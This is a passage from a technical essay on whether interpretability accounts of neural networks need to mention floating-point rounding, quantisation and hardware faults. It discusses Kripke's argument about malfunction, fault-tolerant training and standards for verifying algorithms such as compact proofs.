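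These kernels make a model reproducible on one type of chip. To extend this to several types, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, made the order of additions depend only on the matrices' dimensions. They also avoided the processors' specialised matrix units, whose internal rounding differs between generations and isn't documented by the manufacturer. In seven test cases, three generations of Nvidia processor then returned identical bits for the network's linear layers, which multiply activations by weights. With 32-bit arithmetic but no fixed order, none of the cases matched on all three, though the largest difference was about five millionths of the output's scale.

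Cooper and colleagues also found that two processors can give different answers for a reason unrelated to arithmetic. One of their models normally receives the current date as part of its instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, the change in date alone made answers to up to 37.6% of the prompts differ between processors.

Rounding can also affect the weights a network learns. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's answers while another computes the updates to its weights, and the two may round differently. Thinking Machines trained a model this way without correcting for the mismatch, and its reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly both when the two programs' results matched bit for bit and when they differed but the researchers applied a standard statistical correction.

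### A precision fault in production

A rounding difference can cause errors even after the forward pass has finished. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models occasionally dropped the most probable next token when they ran on Google's TPUs. The models computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, had moved some operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, two steps that should have identified the same token as most probable sometimes identified different ones, and the correct token was dropped.

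Anthropic worked around the problem at first. In August 2025 its engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. None of this altered the weights. A correct account of how Claude computes its probabilities could still have failed to predict what users saw, because the fault was in the code that chose a token from those probabilities.

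The second bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. This matters for interpretability research because its tools also add code that reads or overwrites values during a run. Schlögl and colleagues checked for this kind of interference when they recorded every layer's results, and confirmed that the recording did not change which platforms agreed with each other.

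### Rounding that does computational work

In all these cases, the network has to work despite rounding, but OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a network that depends on it. The network had three layers and no activation function such as ReLU. Such layers only multiply and add, so in exact arithmetic a stack of them can't compute anything that a single layer can't.

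Floating point breaks this rule near zero. The smallest positive number, m, that the 32-bit format stores with full precision is 2^−126, or about 10^−38. The format can store numbers closer to zero less precisely, but the TensorFlow library switched this off for most operations, so those numbers became zero, which is called *underflow*. For example, 2.5m − 1.6m + m should equal 1.9m. If the machine starts from the left, it first gets 0.9m, which becomes 0, and the total is m. If it starts with −1.6m + m, it gets −0.6m, which also becomes 0, and the total is 2.5m.

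OpenAI's code divided the first layer's outputs by 2^125 to bring them into this range. An output v then survives only if it is at least 1/2 in size, because 1/2 divided by 2^125 is exactly m. In the original units, the layer returns

v if |v| ≥ 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

This is an activation function, even though the network's equations don't contain one.

Ordinary training by backpropagation couldn't make use of the threshold, because it works from the equations, which leave the threshold out. OpenAI instead used evolution strategies, which try many small random changes to the weights, run the network with each of them, and move the weights in the direction that helped. Like Thompson's search on the FPGA, this method scores what the machine actually does. The network trained this way classified 96.7% of test images of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 92% for the same network trained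 by backpropagation. On the training images, the figures were over 99% and 94%.

Someone who analysed this network through its textbook equations would wrongly conclude that it was linear, because those equations leave out the threshold. Once the threshold is included, the equations describe the network correctly, and any computer could run them at any precision. The example is therefore weaker evidence against separating algorithms from hardware than it may seem. On a machine that keeps numbers smaller than m, the same weights should behave almost linearly and lose most of their advantage.

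A network seems unlikely to come to depend on underflow by accident, since backpropagation doesn't account for the effect and OpenAI had to scale the activations down to produce it. A similar dependence is more likely to arise from training methods that score the machine's real output or include rounding in the training loop.

### The matching network in eight bits

The thirteen-variable matching network shows how rounding can destroy an algorithm without contributing anything to it. The network outputs 0 for "yes" and a positive number for "no", but that number is only 0.01, the difference between 1 and the weight of 0.99. The table shows the results in three formats, including E4M3, an 8-bit format with four exponent bits and three fraction bits.

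| Format | Significant binary digits | 0.99 becomes | Output when exactly one pair matches | Correct answers, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 24 | about 0.99000001 | about 0.01 | 16 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.98828125 | 0.01171875 | 16 |
| E4M3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

Rounding to bfloat16 moves the weight of 0.99 slightly further from 1, which slightly widens the gap between "yes" and "no". In E4M3, the nearest available numbers are 0.9375 and 1, so the weight rounds to 1, the gap disappears, and the network always answers "yes". Six significant bits would be enough to preserve the gap, because 0.99 would then round to 63/64.

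The order of additions makes no difference in any of these formats. On each of the 16 inputs, no sum in the network has more than two nonzero terms, and floating-point addition gives the same result for two numbers in either order. So a network may be sensitive to the number format but not to the order of operations.

Even in E4M3, the first layer still encodes whether each pair matches, so the algorithm's two intermediate variables are present. But swapping in that layer's values from another input never changes the output. Across all swaps of "the second pair matches", the algorithm predicts "yes" half the time, so interchange intervention accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

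The network would work perfectly in E4M3 with a weight of 0.9375, so the format alone doesn't cause the failure. Any weight from 0 up to but not including 1 gives the right answers. Whether the network implements the algorithm therefore depends on both its weights and its arithmetic, and a claim that it does is incomplete if it mentions only the weights.

Trained networks may be harder to repair after rounding. *Every Bit Counts* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer trained to judge equality, a task much like comparing one pair. After its weights and activations were rounded to low-precision formats, 500 further rounds of training that accounted for the rounding improved it very little.

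### Whether rounding shapes what networks learn

Rounding might also affect the algorithm less directly, by influencing how training arranges a network's activations. The layers of a transformer communicate through the *residual stream*, a vector of activations to which each layer adds its output. Trained models favour particular positions in this vector, although in theory none should be special, because one could rotate the whole vector and adjust the weights to compensate. Floating point seemed a likely cause, since a computer rounds each position separately, so its errors depend on the choice of axes.

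Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) confidently ruled out this suspicion in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, along with layer normalisation, which rescales the activations. They provisionally blamed Adam, a training method that adjusts the size of its updates separately for each dimension. A follow-up, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, explains why Adam would matter. If one rotates a network's parameters before training and reverses the rotation afterwards, plain gradient descent produces the same network as without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

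This evidence supports ignoring the arithmetic, but it covers only one feature of trained networks. The best explanation for that feature is a training rule that can be stated without mentioning the machine, although the feature had looked as if it might come from the machine.

### Whether features and circuits survive quantisation

Quantisation stores a network's weights, and sometimes its activations, in fewer bits to save memory and time. It is a bigger change than moving to another chip, because the rounded weights define a different ideal network. Interpretability researchers usually study the original, while companies often deploy the quantised version.

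In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) tested whether findings about a model carry over to its rounded version. A sparse autoencoder had already identified thousands of interpretable features in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Duan rounded the model's weights, ran both versions on the same text, and applied the same autoencoder to each. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activity in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9. The table compares feature survival with perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text.

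| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity (lower is better) | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At seven bits, the model predicted text slightly better than the original even though almost a fifth of its features had changed noticeably. At six bits, about half had changed, but none had a correlation below 0.5, so rounding had degraded these features without eliminating them. Features that never responded strongly to anything were the most fragile.

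The figures probably overstate how much of the computation changed. Duan used the simplest rounding method, and companies often use more careful ones. A blurred feature may also still work, since the later layers don't need a correlation of 0.9 with the original. Other measures suggest less change. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) finds about as many inactive neurons in 4-bit and 8-bit models as in the originals. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) reports that in image classifiers, the regions that two explanation methods pick out still drive the predictions at four bits. But these tests are coarser, and a network could pass both even if its algorithm had changed.

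*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026), a study of four-bit activations, comes closest to testing circuits. The quantiser divides the range up to a token's largest activation into seven equal steps and rounds every value to the nearest step. Anything smaller than a fourteenth of the largest activation therefore becomes zero. If a few activations are 20 times the typical size, as can happen in language models, most of the others are rounded to zero.

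This is the same kind of rounding to zero that OpenAI's linear network relied on, but here it removes information the model needs. It made models much worse at retrieving facts from earlier in a text, and did far more damage than random noise of the same size. The usual remedy is to rotate the activations before rounding them and rotate them back afterwards, which spreads the large values over many positions. In exact arithmetic the two rotations cancel out, so this change of coordinates doesn't affect the ideal network, but it can greatly affect the deployed one.

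Sathyanarayanan and Xu used activation patching on three models to trace how the damage reached the output. It passed through the same few dozen attention heads as the effect of random noise. No single head or path carried it, and keeping those heads at eight bits didn't repair it. This looks more like a circuit working with a poorer signal than one algorithm replacing another. The evidence is indirect, though, because the patching showed where the damage travelled and did not test a particular algorithm. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026), whose title distinguishes these two kinds of failure, describes the use of interpretability tools on quantised models as still preliminary.

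### How researchers handle numerics, and what would settle the question

Researchers often compute so precisely that rounding hardly matters. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), a study of which attention heads GPT-2 models use to identify an indirect object, swapped the outputs of all 16,384 combinations of 14 heads. It reports that its version of the model agreed with a reference version to within 5 × 10^−13 in 64-bit arithmetic. Such an experiment is about as close as anyone can get to studying the ideal network, but it does not show whether the results hold in the 16-bit arithmetic that most deployed models use.

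Yuan and colleagues recommend using 32-bit arithmetic for single runs and reporting averages with error bars for random sampling. They also recommend reporting the type and number of processors and the batch size alongside published scores. Interpretability researchers could report the same details with little extra work.

Another approach treats rounding as random noise, which is convenient but not always accurate. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) repeatedly added the same million numbers in different orders. With one summing method, the errors followed the bell curve that people usually assume, but with another they did not. Sathyanarayanan and Xu's result is a stronger reason for caution, because real rounding did more harm than random noise of the same size.

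Two fairly easy experiments would help show what rounding does in a particular network. The first is to run the same weights at higher precision. If rounding only interferes with the computation, the network should do at least as well as before. If accuracy falls, as it should for OpenAI's linear network, rounding was contributing to the network's performance. The second is to replace the rounding errors with random ones of the same size. If the behaviour stays the same, an explanation of it doesn't need to mention how the machine rounds.

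Neither experiment shows whether a network still runs a particular algorithm. To test that, researchers would have to start with a well-supported algorithm, such as the addition that Feucht and colleagues traced to 28 neurons, and repeat the interchange interventions across several number formats, batch sizes and types of chip. They should keep the alignment map fixed, because a new search at each precision might find a different map that happened to work. They should also compare the models' probabilities as well as their chosen tokens, since a tiny numerical difference can flip the choice between two nearly tied tokens when nothing important has changed. If accuracy under intervention stayed the same down to 16 bits and fell only when ordinary accuracy did, researchers would have good reason to leave the details of the arithmetic out of their explanations. If accuracy under intervention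 fell before ordinary accuracy did, the quantised model would be getting its answers in some other way.

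## Whether hardware faults are noise, malfunction or part of the computation

Unlike rounding, which happens even when a machine works as designed, a hardware fault is a departure from the design. Most people would leave faults out of an account of a network's algorithm, just as an account of long division leaves out slips of the pen. This seems right for most networks in use today, but harder to defend for a network that learned on faulty hardware. Leaving faults out also assumes that there is something the machine should have computed.

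### What goes wrong in a chip

The simplest fault is a flipped bit, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a healthy chip, and memory usually has extra bits for detecting and repairing such flips. Other faults come from defective circuits, which can fail repeatedly. Engineers call it *silent data corruption* when hardware returns a wrong result without reporting an error.

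The Chinese technology company ByteDance took part in two studies of the problem, both published in July 2026. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, traced one fault to a single unit inside a graphics processor. The unit made errors only when it used its matrix-multiplication circuits; its other circuits handled the same inputs correctly. On another processor, one bit of a number changed between being saved and read back, and the memory's error correction did not react.

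Defective processors often return correct results. Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty processor. The correct answer was −8.58 × 10^20, but the processor occasionally returned one of only three wrong values, which were a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, and infinity. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective processors. When they reran the work that had exposed each fault, some processors failed every time and others about once in a hundred million attempts. Some failed only for inputs of a certain size. About 40% of the faults first appeared around a year after installation, probably because heavy use slowly changes the resistance of the circuits.

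Meta (2025) puts the rate of silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older kind of random bit flip. The table shows how often silent corruption has affected large training runs. Zheng and colleagues collected the figures in the first two rows from other companies, and the last row is from Lei and colleagues.

| Company | Published figure | Roughly equivalent to |
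|---|---|---|
| Meta | On 16,000 processors, a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, 1.4% of them from silent corruption | One every eight days |
| Google | One event every one to two weeks in its TPU clusters | The same |
| ByteDance | 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour) | One every eight days on 10,000 processors |

The close agreement is partly a coincidence. Meta's figure covers failures that somebody noticed, whereas only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible training failure. ByteDance's detector also checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications, and incidents became rarer as engineers removed the 13 processors responsible.

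A hardware fault during training can change the weights, but someone explaining the finished network can start from the weights it ended up with. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes training on pairs of healthy and faulty machines. The effect varied from one faulty machine to another and depended on how the training error changes as the weights change. A fault during a forward pass after training leaves the weights unchanged but makes the deployed network depart from the ideal one.

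### How engineers recognise a fault

The size of an error doesn't show whether faulty hardware caused it. When Zheng and colleagues ran the same training job on 128 healthy processors instead of 64, the software divided the work differently, and the training error changed by more than it did when they used a faulty processor.

To find the defective processor, they first fix the order of additions and the random choices, so that healthy processors return identical bits. They then replay the suspect training steps and look for a processor whose results differ from the others'. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), an account of Meta's training on AMD processors, describes a similar method. Meta's software compares every pair of processors in a server and removes the server from use if one processor's results differ from those of all the others.

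Voting is a good way to find defects, but a defect can't be defined as disagreement with the majority. If every processor of one model had the same design error, they would all agree on the wrong result. A mismatch can also have a cause other than hardware, as when a bug in ByteDance's own training software set off Lei and colleagues' detector. To decide that a mismatch is a hardware fault, engineers rely on knowing what the chip should have done.

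### Kripke's argument about malfunction

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that we can't get this knowledge from a machine's physical behaviour. He made the argument in a long footnote to *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) and expanded it in lectures in 1984. His target was functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a program, but the argument applies to any computing machine.

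Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, uses "quus", a function that Kripke invented, to explain why a machine's behaviour may not show whether it has malfunctioned. x quus y is x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. A machine that has only received numbers below 57, and has always returned their sum, could be computing either addition or quus. If it then receives 68 and 57 and returns 5, it could be a malfunctioning adder or a quus machine that is working correctly.

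Watching a machine for longer won't settle which program it is running, because any physical machine has limited memory and eventually breaks down, so there are always sums it will never do. Asking what it would have answered if it had not malfunctioned doesn't help either, because we can't say what counts as a malfunction until we know the program. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, considers this the most important step. Malfunctioning is a relation between an object and a program, not a physical property of the object alone. A stuck gear that is a defect relative to one program may be required by another.

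According to Kripke, the designers' intentions determine an ordinary computer's program. If an identical object fell from the sky, nothing about it would determine which program it was failing to follow.

One could object that an engineer can look inside the machine for a circuit that compares numbers with 57. This would rule out many rival programs, but calling a circuit an adder is an idealisation that ignores what it does when it overheats or wears out. Philosophers have also questioned the argument directly. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the standard account of how a physical system computes a function can avoid the circle. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* argues that an artefact must have an intended function, so its malfunctions are as real as anything else in the world. *A Sceptical Paradox for Computational Artefacts* takes Kripke's scepticism further, arguing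 that if no fact about a person's mind determines what they mean by "plus", designers' intentions can't determine what a chip should compute either.

These doubts make little practical difference for chips, because it is fairly clear what counts as a malfunction in a machine that implements weights. Manufacturers and the floating-point standard specify what a multiplication should return, and nobody thinks ByteDance's faulty unit was designed to return something else. The weights specify the rest of what the machine should compute, because whoever loads them intends the machine to compute with them.

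### What a trained network should compute

There is no comparable specification of the algorithm the weights should implement. Engineers choose only a training objective, a formula that scores the network's outputs. If all the training examples were sums of numbers below 57, the objective would give addition and quus the same score.

Kripke's argument faces a similar problem with brains, which have no designer unless natural selection counts as one. Feser, following the philosopher Jeff Buechner, replies that for any program natural selection might have favoured, another would have equal survival value. The same problem arises for training, except that engineers can add examples. An example with larger numbers would rule out quus, but not a similar function that differs from addition only for even larger numbers.

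Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a network that almost implements an algorithm M and exactly implements a messier one, M\*. Suppose, for example, that a network performs the matching task with 100 shapes. It behaves as the pair-checking algorithm, M, predicts, except that it treats a square followed by a rhombus as a match when they are the second pair. There are 10,000 possible second pairs, so it gives the wrong answer to one input in 10,000. M\* is the same as M, except that its variable for the second pair also counts a square followed by a rhombus as matching. By their definition, the network implements M\* and only approximates M.

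If M is the right description, the network misrepresents the square and the rhombus as matching, which explains its wrong answer. If M\* is right, the network correctly represents the property "matching, or a square followed by a rhombus", and nothing inside it has gone wrong. Someone who always chose the most accurate description would therefore never find a network misrepresenting anything. This is awkward because, on many philosophical accounts, a state that can't misrepresent doesn't represent at all.

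Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons to prefer M. One is that a larger system around the network may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, which moves the network towards M as an ideal. Training does this if the examples include the square and the rhombus, and developers do it when they retrain a model on reported mistakes. But this reason is weaker for a network whose weights no longer change, or whose training never included that pair.

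The other reason is that M is simpler, and simpler algorithms may predict behaviour better. According to Burgess, Kripke doubted a similar appeal to simplicity because nobody had worked out how to measure it and any human measure would itself need interpretation. The doubt has less force here because researchers can test predictions. M should better predict what the network does with a new set of shapes, which the exception in M\* doesn't cover, though M\* is better for a square and a rhombus. In practice, a researcher can state M and list the exceptions, which works if the list is short.

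A mistake in the weights can produce the same errors as a fault in the machine. Running the same weights on a healthy machine usually distinguishes them. If the network still confuses the two shapes, the mistake is in the weights, and the choice between M and M\* arises. If it doesn't, the first machine was faulty or, in a borderline case, rounded differently.

### Training language models on simulated faults

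The networks in all these examples were trained as if their arithmetic would be reliable. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, trained language models to work despite faults, with the aim of saving energy. The energy needed to switch a logic gate is proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts the energy by three-quarters but makes the gate less reliable.

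The proposed chip detects its own errors and relies on the model to tolerate them. It stores a small remainder alongside each number. For example, 37 and 24 leave remainders of 2 and 3 when divided by 7, so their product, 888, must leave 2 × 3 = 6. If a fault changes 888 to 889, the remainder becomes 0 and the check fails. The chip checks its running total after every four multiplications. If the check fails, it discards all four products, which has the same effect as setting four neighbouring numbers in a matrix to zero.

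McCourt and colleagues simulated these faults on ordinary hardware. They trained thousands of models in 16 sizes, from 7.9 million to 930 million weights, on text from the web. In the main matrix products, each block of four entries became zero with probability p, which ranged from 0 to 0.2. The remaining operations, which make up less than 1% of the arithmetic in large models, had no faults. New blocks failed for every piece of text on every pass, so unlike a network trained on a single analog device, a model couldn't adapt to a fixed pattern of damage.

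To measure the cost of the faults, they compared each model with fault-free ones. L(p, N, D) is the prediction error of a model with N weights that trained on D tokens and ran with fault rate p. The effective size η (eta) is the size of the fault-free model with the same error:

L(0, η, D) = L(p, N, D)

The *useful capacity* is the ratio η/N. If a model with 100 million weights does as well on faulty hardware as one with 60 million on perfect hardware, its useful capacity is 0.6. The other 40% of its weights in effect compensate for the faults.

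As the models grew, useful capacity first fell and then, beyond a certain size, rose again. Within the range of the experiments, it followed the formula

ln(η/N) = −c0 − c1·n + c2·n²

where n is the logarithm of the model's size relative to 40 million weights, and the coefficients depend on the fault rate. The term with c1 lowers capacity as n increases. The squared term raises it and eventually outweighs the other, so capacity is lowest at n = c1/(2·c2).

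The usual formula for how a model's error falls with its size has no squared term, and it fitted the models with faults badly. The recovery also appears in the measurements once the researchers subtract the estimated effect of limited training data, so it depends on that subtraction but not on the exact formula used. The subtraction matters because the capacities are for unlimited training data, which no real model has. Models with higher fault rates also needed more text to reach the same performance.

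Models trained without faults did much worse when faults appeared. In tests on models with 50 million weights, even low fault rates damaged their predictions. The faults made the models spread probability over too many possible next tokens, which a simple rescaling could correct, but they also distorted the probabilities in a way that no rescaling could fix. At high enough fault rates, models trained on more text did worse than models trained on less. McCourt and colleagues suspect that ordinary models depend on a few unusually large weights, and cite evidence that such extreme values become more numerous with longer training. The performance of models trained with faults barely fell until the fault rate exceeded the rate used in training.

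### The conjectured threshold

McCourt and colleagues think the recovery in capacity strongly suggests that the larger models have learned an efficient error-correcting code. The simplest way to protect information is to keep several copies. Models that relied on this would need ever more copies as they grew, and their useful capacity would fall towards zero. A "good" code, in the coding theorists' sense, instead spreads information over many parts, so that the share needed for protection stays the same however large the system becomes.

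They conjecture that at any fault rate below some threshold, useful capacity would stay above some positive level however large the model became. Their experiments neither reached such a threshold nor showed that one exists. The formula can't hold at every size, because it would eventually give a capacity above 1, which would mean that faults improved the model.

The effect of faults on larger models depends on the lowest error that a model of unlimited size could reach. If faults raise this floor noticeably, a faulty model can never match the error of a large enough fault-free one, and capacity falls to zero as models grow. If faults hardly raise it, capacity could level off near 1. Even the largest models tested had errors too far above the floor for the researchers to measure it, so they assumed it was the same at every fault rate. They estimate that an experiment with models of about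 100 billion weights would take roughly 100 million GPU-hours, compared with 40,000 for theirs.

The evidence for a code is also indirect, since it comes from the models' errors and not from their weights or activations. The simulated faults were less severe than those in ByteDance's processors. They were random and independent, and the simulated chip always detected them and replaced the faulty values with zeros. A defective unit may instead repeat the same error or return infinity, so the results don't show that these models would keep working despite silent data corruption.

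### When the algorithm has to mention faults

If training under faults produces error correction, a description of the network's algorithm that leaves out the faults will be incomplete. Suppose a matching network stores "the second pair matches" in three places and uses the majority value. On hardware without faults, the three copies always agree, so the ordinary pair-checking algorithm predicts every answer. But that algorithm doesn't explain why there are three copies, or predict that the network will still answer correctly if it loses one copy but may fail if it loses two.

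A better description of the algorithm would include the three copies, the vote, and the probability p of losing any copy. It includes faults but not voltages or transistors, so it is still separate from any particular piece of hardware and applies to any chip with similar faults. The loss of a copy can be one of the algorithm's variables, as temperature can be in an account of Thompson's circuit.

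The faults themselves probably don't contribute to the computation, since the models trained with faults made nearly the same predictions whether or not faults occurred. Rounding in OpenAI's linear network, by contrast, was part of the computation. So for a model trained under faults, error correction may be part of the algorithm, while the faults are part of the conditions in which it operates.

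### Ablation as a deliberate fault

In an *ablation*, interpretability researchers deliberately remove a component of a network, often by setting its activations to zero, and observe which behaviour gets worse. The block failures in McCourt and colleagues' simulation were in effect small random ablations, so the results also help show what ablation can establish.

If removing a component harms some behaviour, the network depends on that component for the behaviour under the test conditions, but the result doesn't show what the component computes. Even random damage can disrupt an ordinary model's predictions, so researchers should also remove random parts of the same size and check whether removing the component does more harm.

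An intervention that does no harm is harder to interpret, especially in a model that corrects errors. If a researcher removed each of the three copies in the matching network on its own, the answers would never change, and none of the copies would seem to matter. Removing all three together would reveal their role. Interchange interventions have the same weakness. Swapping in one copy from another input leaves the majority unchanged, so the researcher has to swap in all three to see the answer change as the algorithm predicts.

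Redwood Research objects to zeroing components because the rest of the model may not tolerate such unusual values. Training under faults removes this objection for small blocks. A model trained with random zeros encounters them all the time, so zeroing a small block tests it under normal conditions. Zeroing a whole attention head would still be unusual.

A network is harder to study on a faulty machine because the measurements may change the faults. When Zheng and colleagues added code to record intermediate results, the error rates of two defective processors fell.

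### What would settle the question

For an ordinary model, researchers can rerun puzzling behaviour on several machines that work properly. If the behaviour disappears, a fault probably caused it, and an explanation of the weights can leave it out. If it persists, they have to decide between M and M\*. It could help to train the network on more matching problems, leaving out the pair it gets wrong. If the network stopped making the mistake, M would have been a good guide to what the network was learning to do. If the mistake persisted or spread to similar shapes, it would belong in the description.

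The next step for models trained under faults is to find out how they encode their variables. McCourt and colleagues have released their models' weights, so researchers could use alignment search to find a variable that a model stores redundantly, then remove parts of it in different combinations. A model that keeps separate copies should fail once most copies of one variable are gone, even if the rest of the model is intact, while a model that uses a distributed code should tolerate losses almost anywhere until the total damage is too great. Running the same tests on models of equal size trained without faults would show whether the faults produced the redundancy.

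The first test of the threshold may not need to be large. McCourt and colleagues suggest using simple datasets on which small models can get close to the lowest possible error, then checking whether fault tolerance persists as researchers raise that minimum. The trained models also need to run on a real low-voltage chip, where faults may come in clusters and some may go undetected.

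## What counts as verifying an algorithm in a learned network

Engineers verify ordinary software against a specification. A trained network has no specification for its internal steps. It often has none for its behaviour either, because nobody can write down the right answer to every question a language model might receive. Researchers can try to verify that a network performs a task, such as finding the largest of four numbers, or that it does so by a stated algorithm, such as attending to the largest number and copying it. Even a complete check that the network performs the task doesn't show which algorithm it uses, since a lookup table would also pass.

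The table lists five standards, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Standard | What researchers check | What a pass supports | Which network it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching outputs | The network answers test inputs correctly | Behaviour only | Deployed, on the machine that ran the tests |
| Matching interventions | Changes inside the network have the effects the algorithm predicts | The algorithm, if the alignment map is restricted | Deployed, though researchers usually attribute the result to the ideal network |
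| Recovering a known answer | An interpretability method finds an algorithm that its testers already know | The method, not its next answer | Whichever version the testers ran |
| Proof | A theorem guarantees some level of performance | Behaviour, and indirectly the algorithm if the proof is short | Ideal, unless the proof also limits rounding errors |
| Full quantitative explanation | An analysis of the weights accounts for how well the network performs | The reason for the behaviour, though people may not be able to read it | Usually ideal |

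The order is only rough. Checking every possible input shows exactly how accurate a network is, but not what algorithm it uses. A few well-chosen interventions can reveal a lot about the algorithm, though without any guarantee.

### Outputs, interventions and axioms

It is easy to calculate what random tests of a network's outputs establish. If the network fails on a share p of inputs, its chance of passing n random tests is

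(1 − p)^n

If the true failure rate is one in a thousand, the chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure is about 5%. Someone who sees 3,000 passes can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million tests. These results apply only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs.

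Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing test the algorithm itself, but a perfect score is little evidence that the network implements it when the alignment map is flexible enough to do the computation itself. Small mismatches can also add up in an algorithm with many steps. If each of ten steps matches the network 99% of the time, all ten may match only about 90% of the time.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose axioms that address this second problem. The axioms require an interpretation to approximate the network at each step and when the steps are combined. A researcher should therefore test each step on correct inputs, then test the whole sequence up to that step to include the effects of earlier errors. The researcher should also replace parts of the network with their interpreted versions and check that this preserves the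 output.

One example is a transformer that solves 2-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of two-part conditions. In the researchers' interpretation, the first layer reads the conditions and the second tries out possible assignments. The axioms give a clear list of what to check, but the agreement is approximate and the researchers measure it on examples, so passing is good evidence but not a guarantee.

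### Systems whose algorithm is already known

Researchers can also test their methods on a system they already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, while it ran three video games. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some that were essential to only one game. Such a transistor contributes to some basic operation that the game happens to use, so it would be wrong to conclude that it is specifically for *Donkey Kong*, for example. The methods found real patterns in the data but did not recover how the chip processes information.

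Ablating parts of a neural network can lead to the same mistake, so interpretability researchers have built networks whose algorithms are known in advance. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. Compiled weights are much tidier than learned ones, and a method might succeed on them for that reason alone. InterpBench, a benchmark from 2024, partly addresses this problem by training transformers that are constrained to follow a known circuit internally.

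Failures on such tests are more informative than successes. For example, Sutter and colleagues' test with two rival algorithms exposed a general weakness of flexible alignment maps. A success shows only that a method can find that kind of algorithm when it is stored in that way.

A known answer may also hold only in some number formats, as it does for the thirteen-variable matching network.

### Turning an interpretation into a proof

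In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a harder test, in which an interpretation has to shorten a proof. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so the researchers could check them all, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

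In these networks, the attention head gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number increases by 1. So 50 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 49 and about 480 times as much as 45. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, in proportion to their weights. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since accuracy stayed the same when the researchers removed the part of the attention that depends on position. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs.

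A proof in this scheme consists of a program that computes a number b from a network's weights and a theorem that, for any weights, b is no higher than the network's accuracy. Running the program on a network therefore proves that the network's accuracy is at least b. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs, and they tried 102 strategies.

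The longest proof runs the network on every input. A much shorter one checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input (10, 50, 30, 20), these include (10, 50, 10, 20) and (30, 50, 30, 20). If a network of this type is right on all the simplified versions of an input, it is provably right on the input itself. The shorter proof relies on splitting the network into separate paths and on the order of the numbers being unimportant, but it doesn't assume that larger numbers get more attention.

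A still shorter proof relies on the whole interpretation. It groups together all the numbers well below the largest, so it doesn't have to check every combination of three numbers. Because these smaller numbers get little attention, the proof can assume the worst case for how the network copies them without weakening its result much.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
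|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Use the whole interpretation | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |

The last column gives the number of values a proof must take from the network without explaining them. The brute-force proof treats the network as a table with 64 output scores for each of the 2^24 inputs, or 2^30 values in total.

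The reduction in computation grows with the size of the problem. For finding the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would need about 2^148 operations, while the proof based on combinations of three numbers guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in less than two minutes.

### Why small unexplained parts are costly

A proof has to assume that an unexplained part of a network takes whatever value would do the most damage. Gross and colleagues call this a *pessimal ablation*, in contrast to an ordinary ablation, which sets the part to some neutral value.

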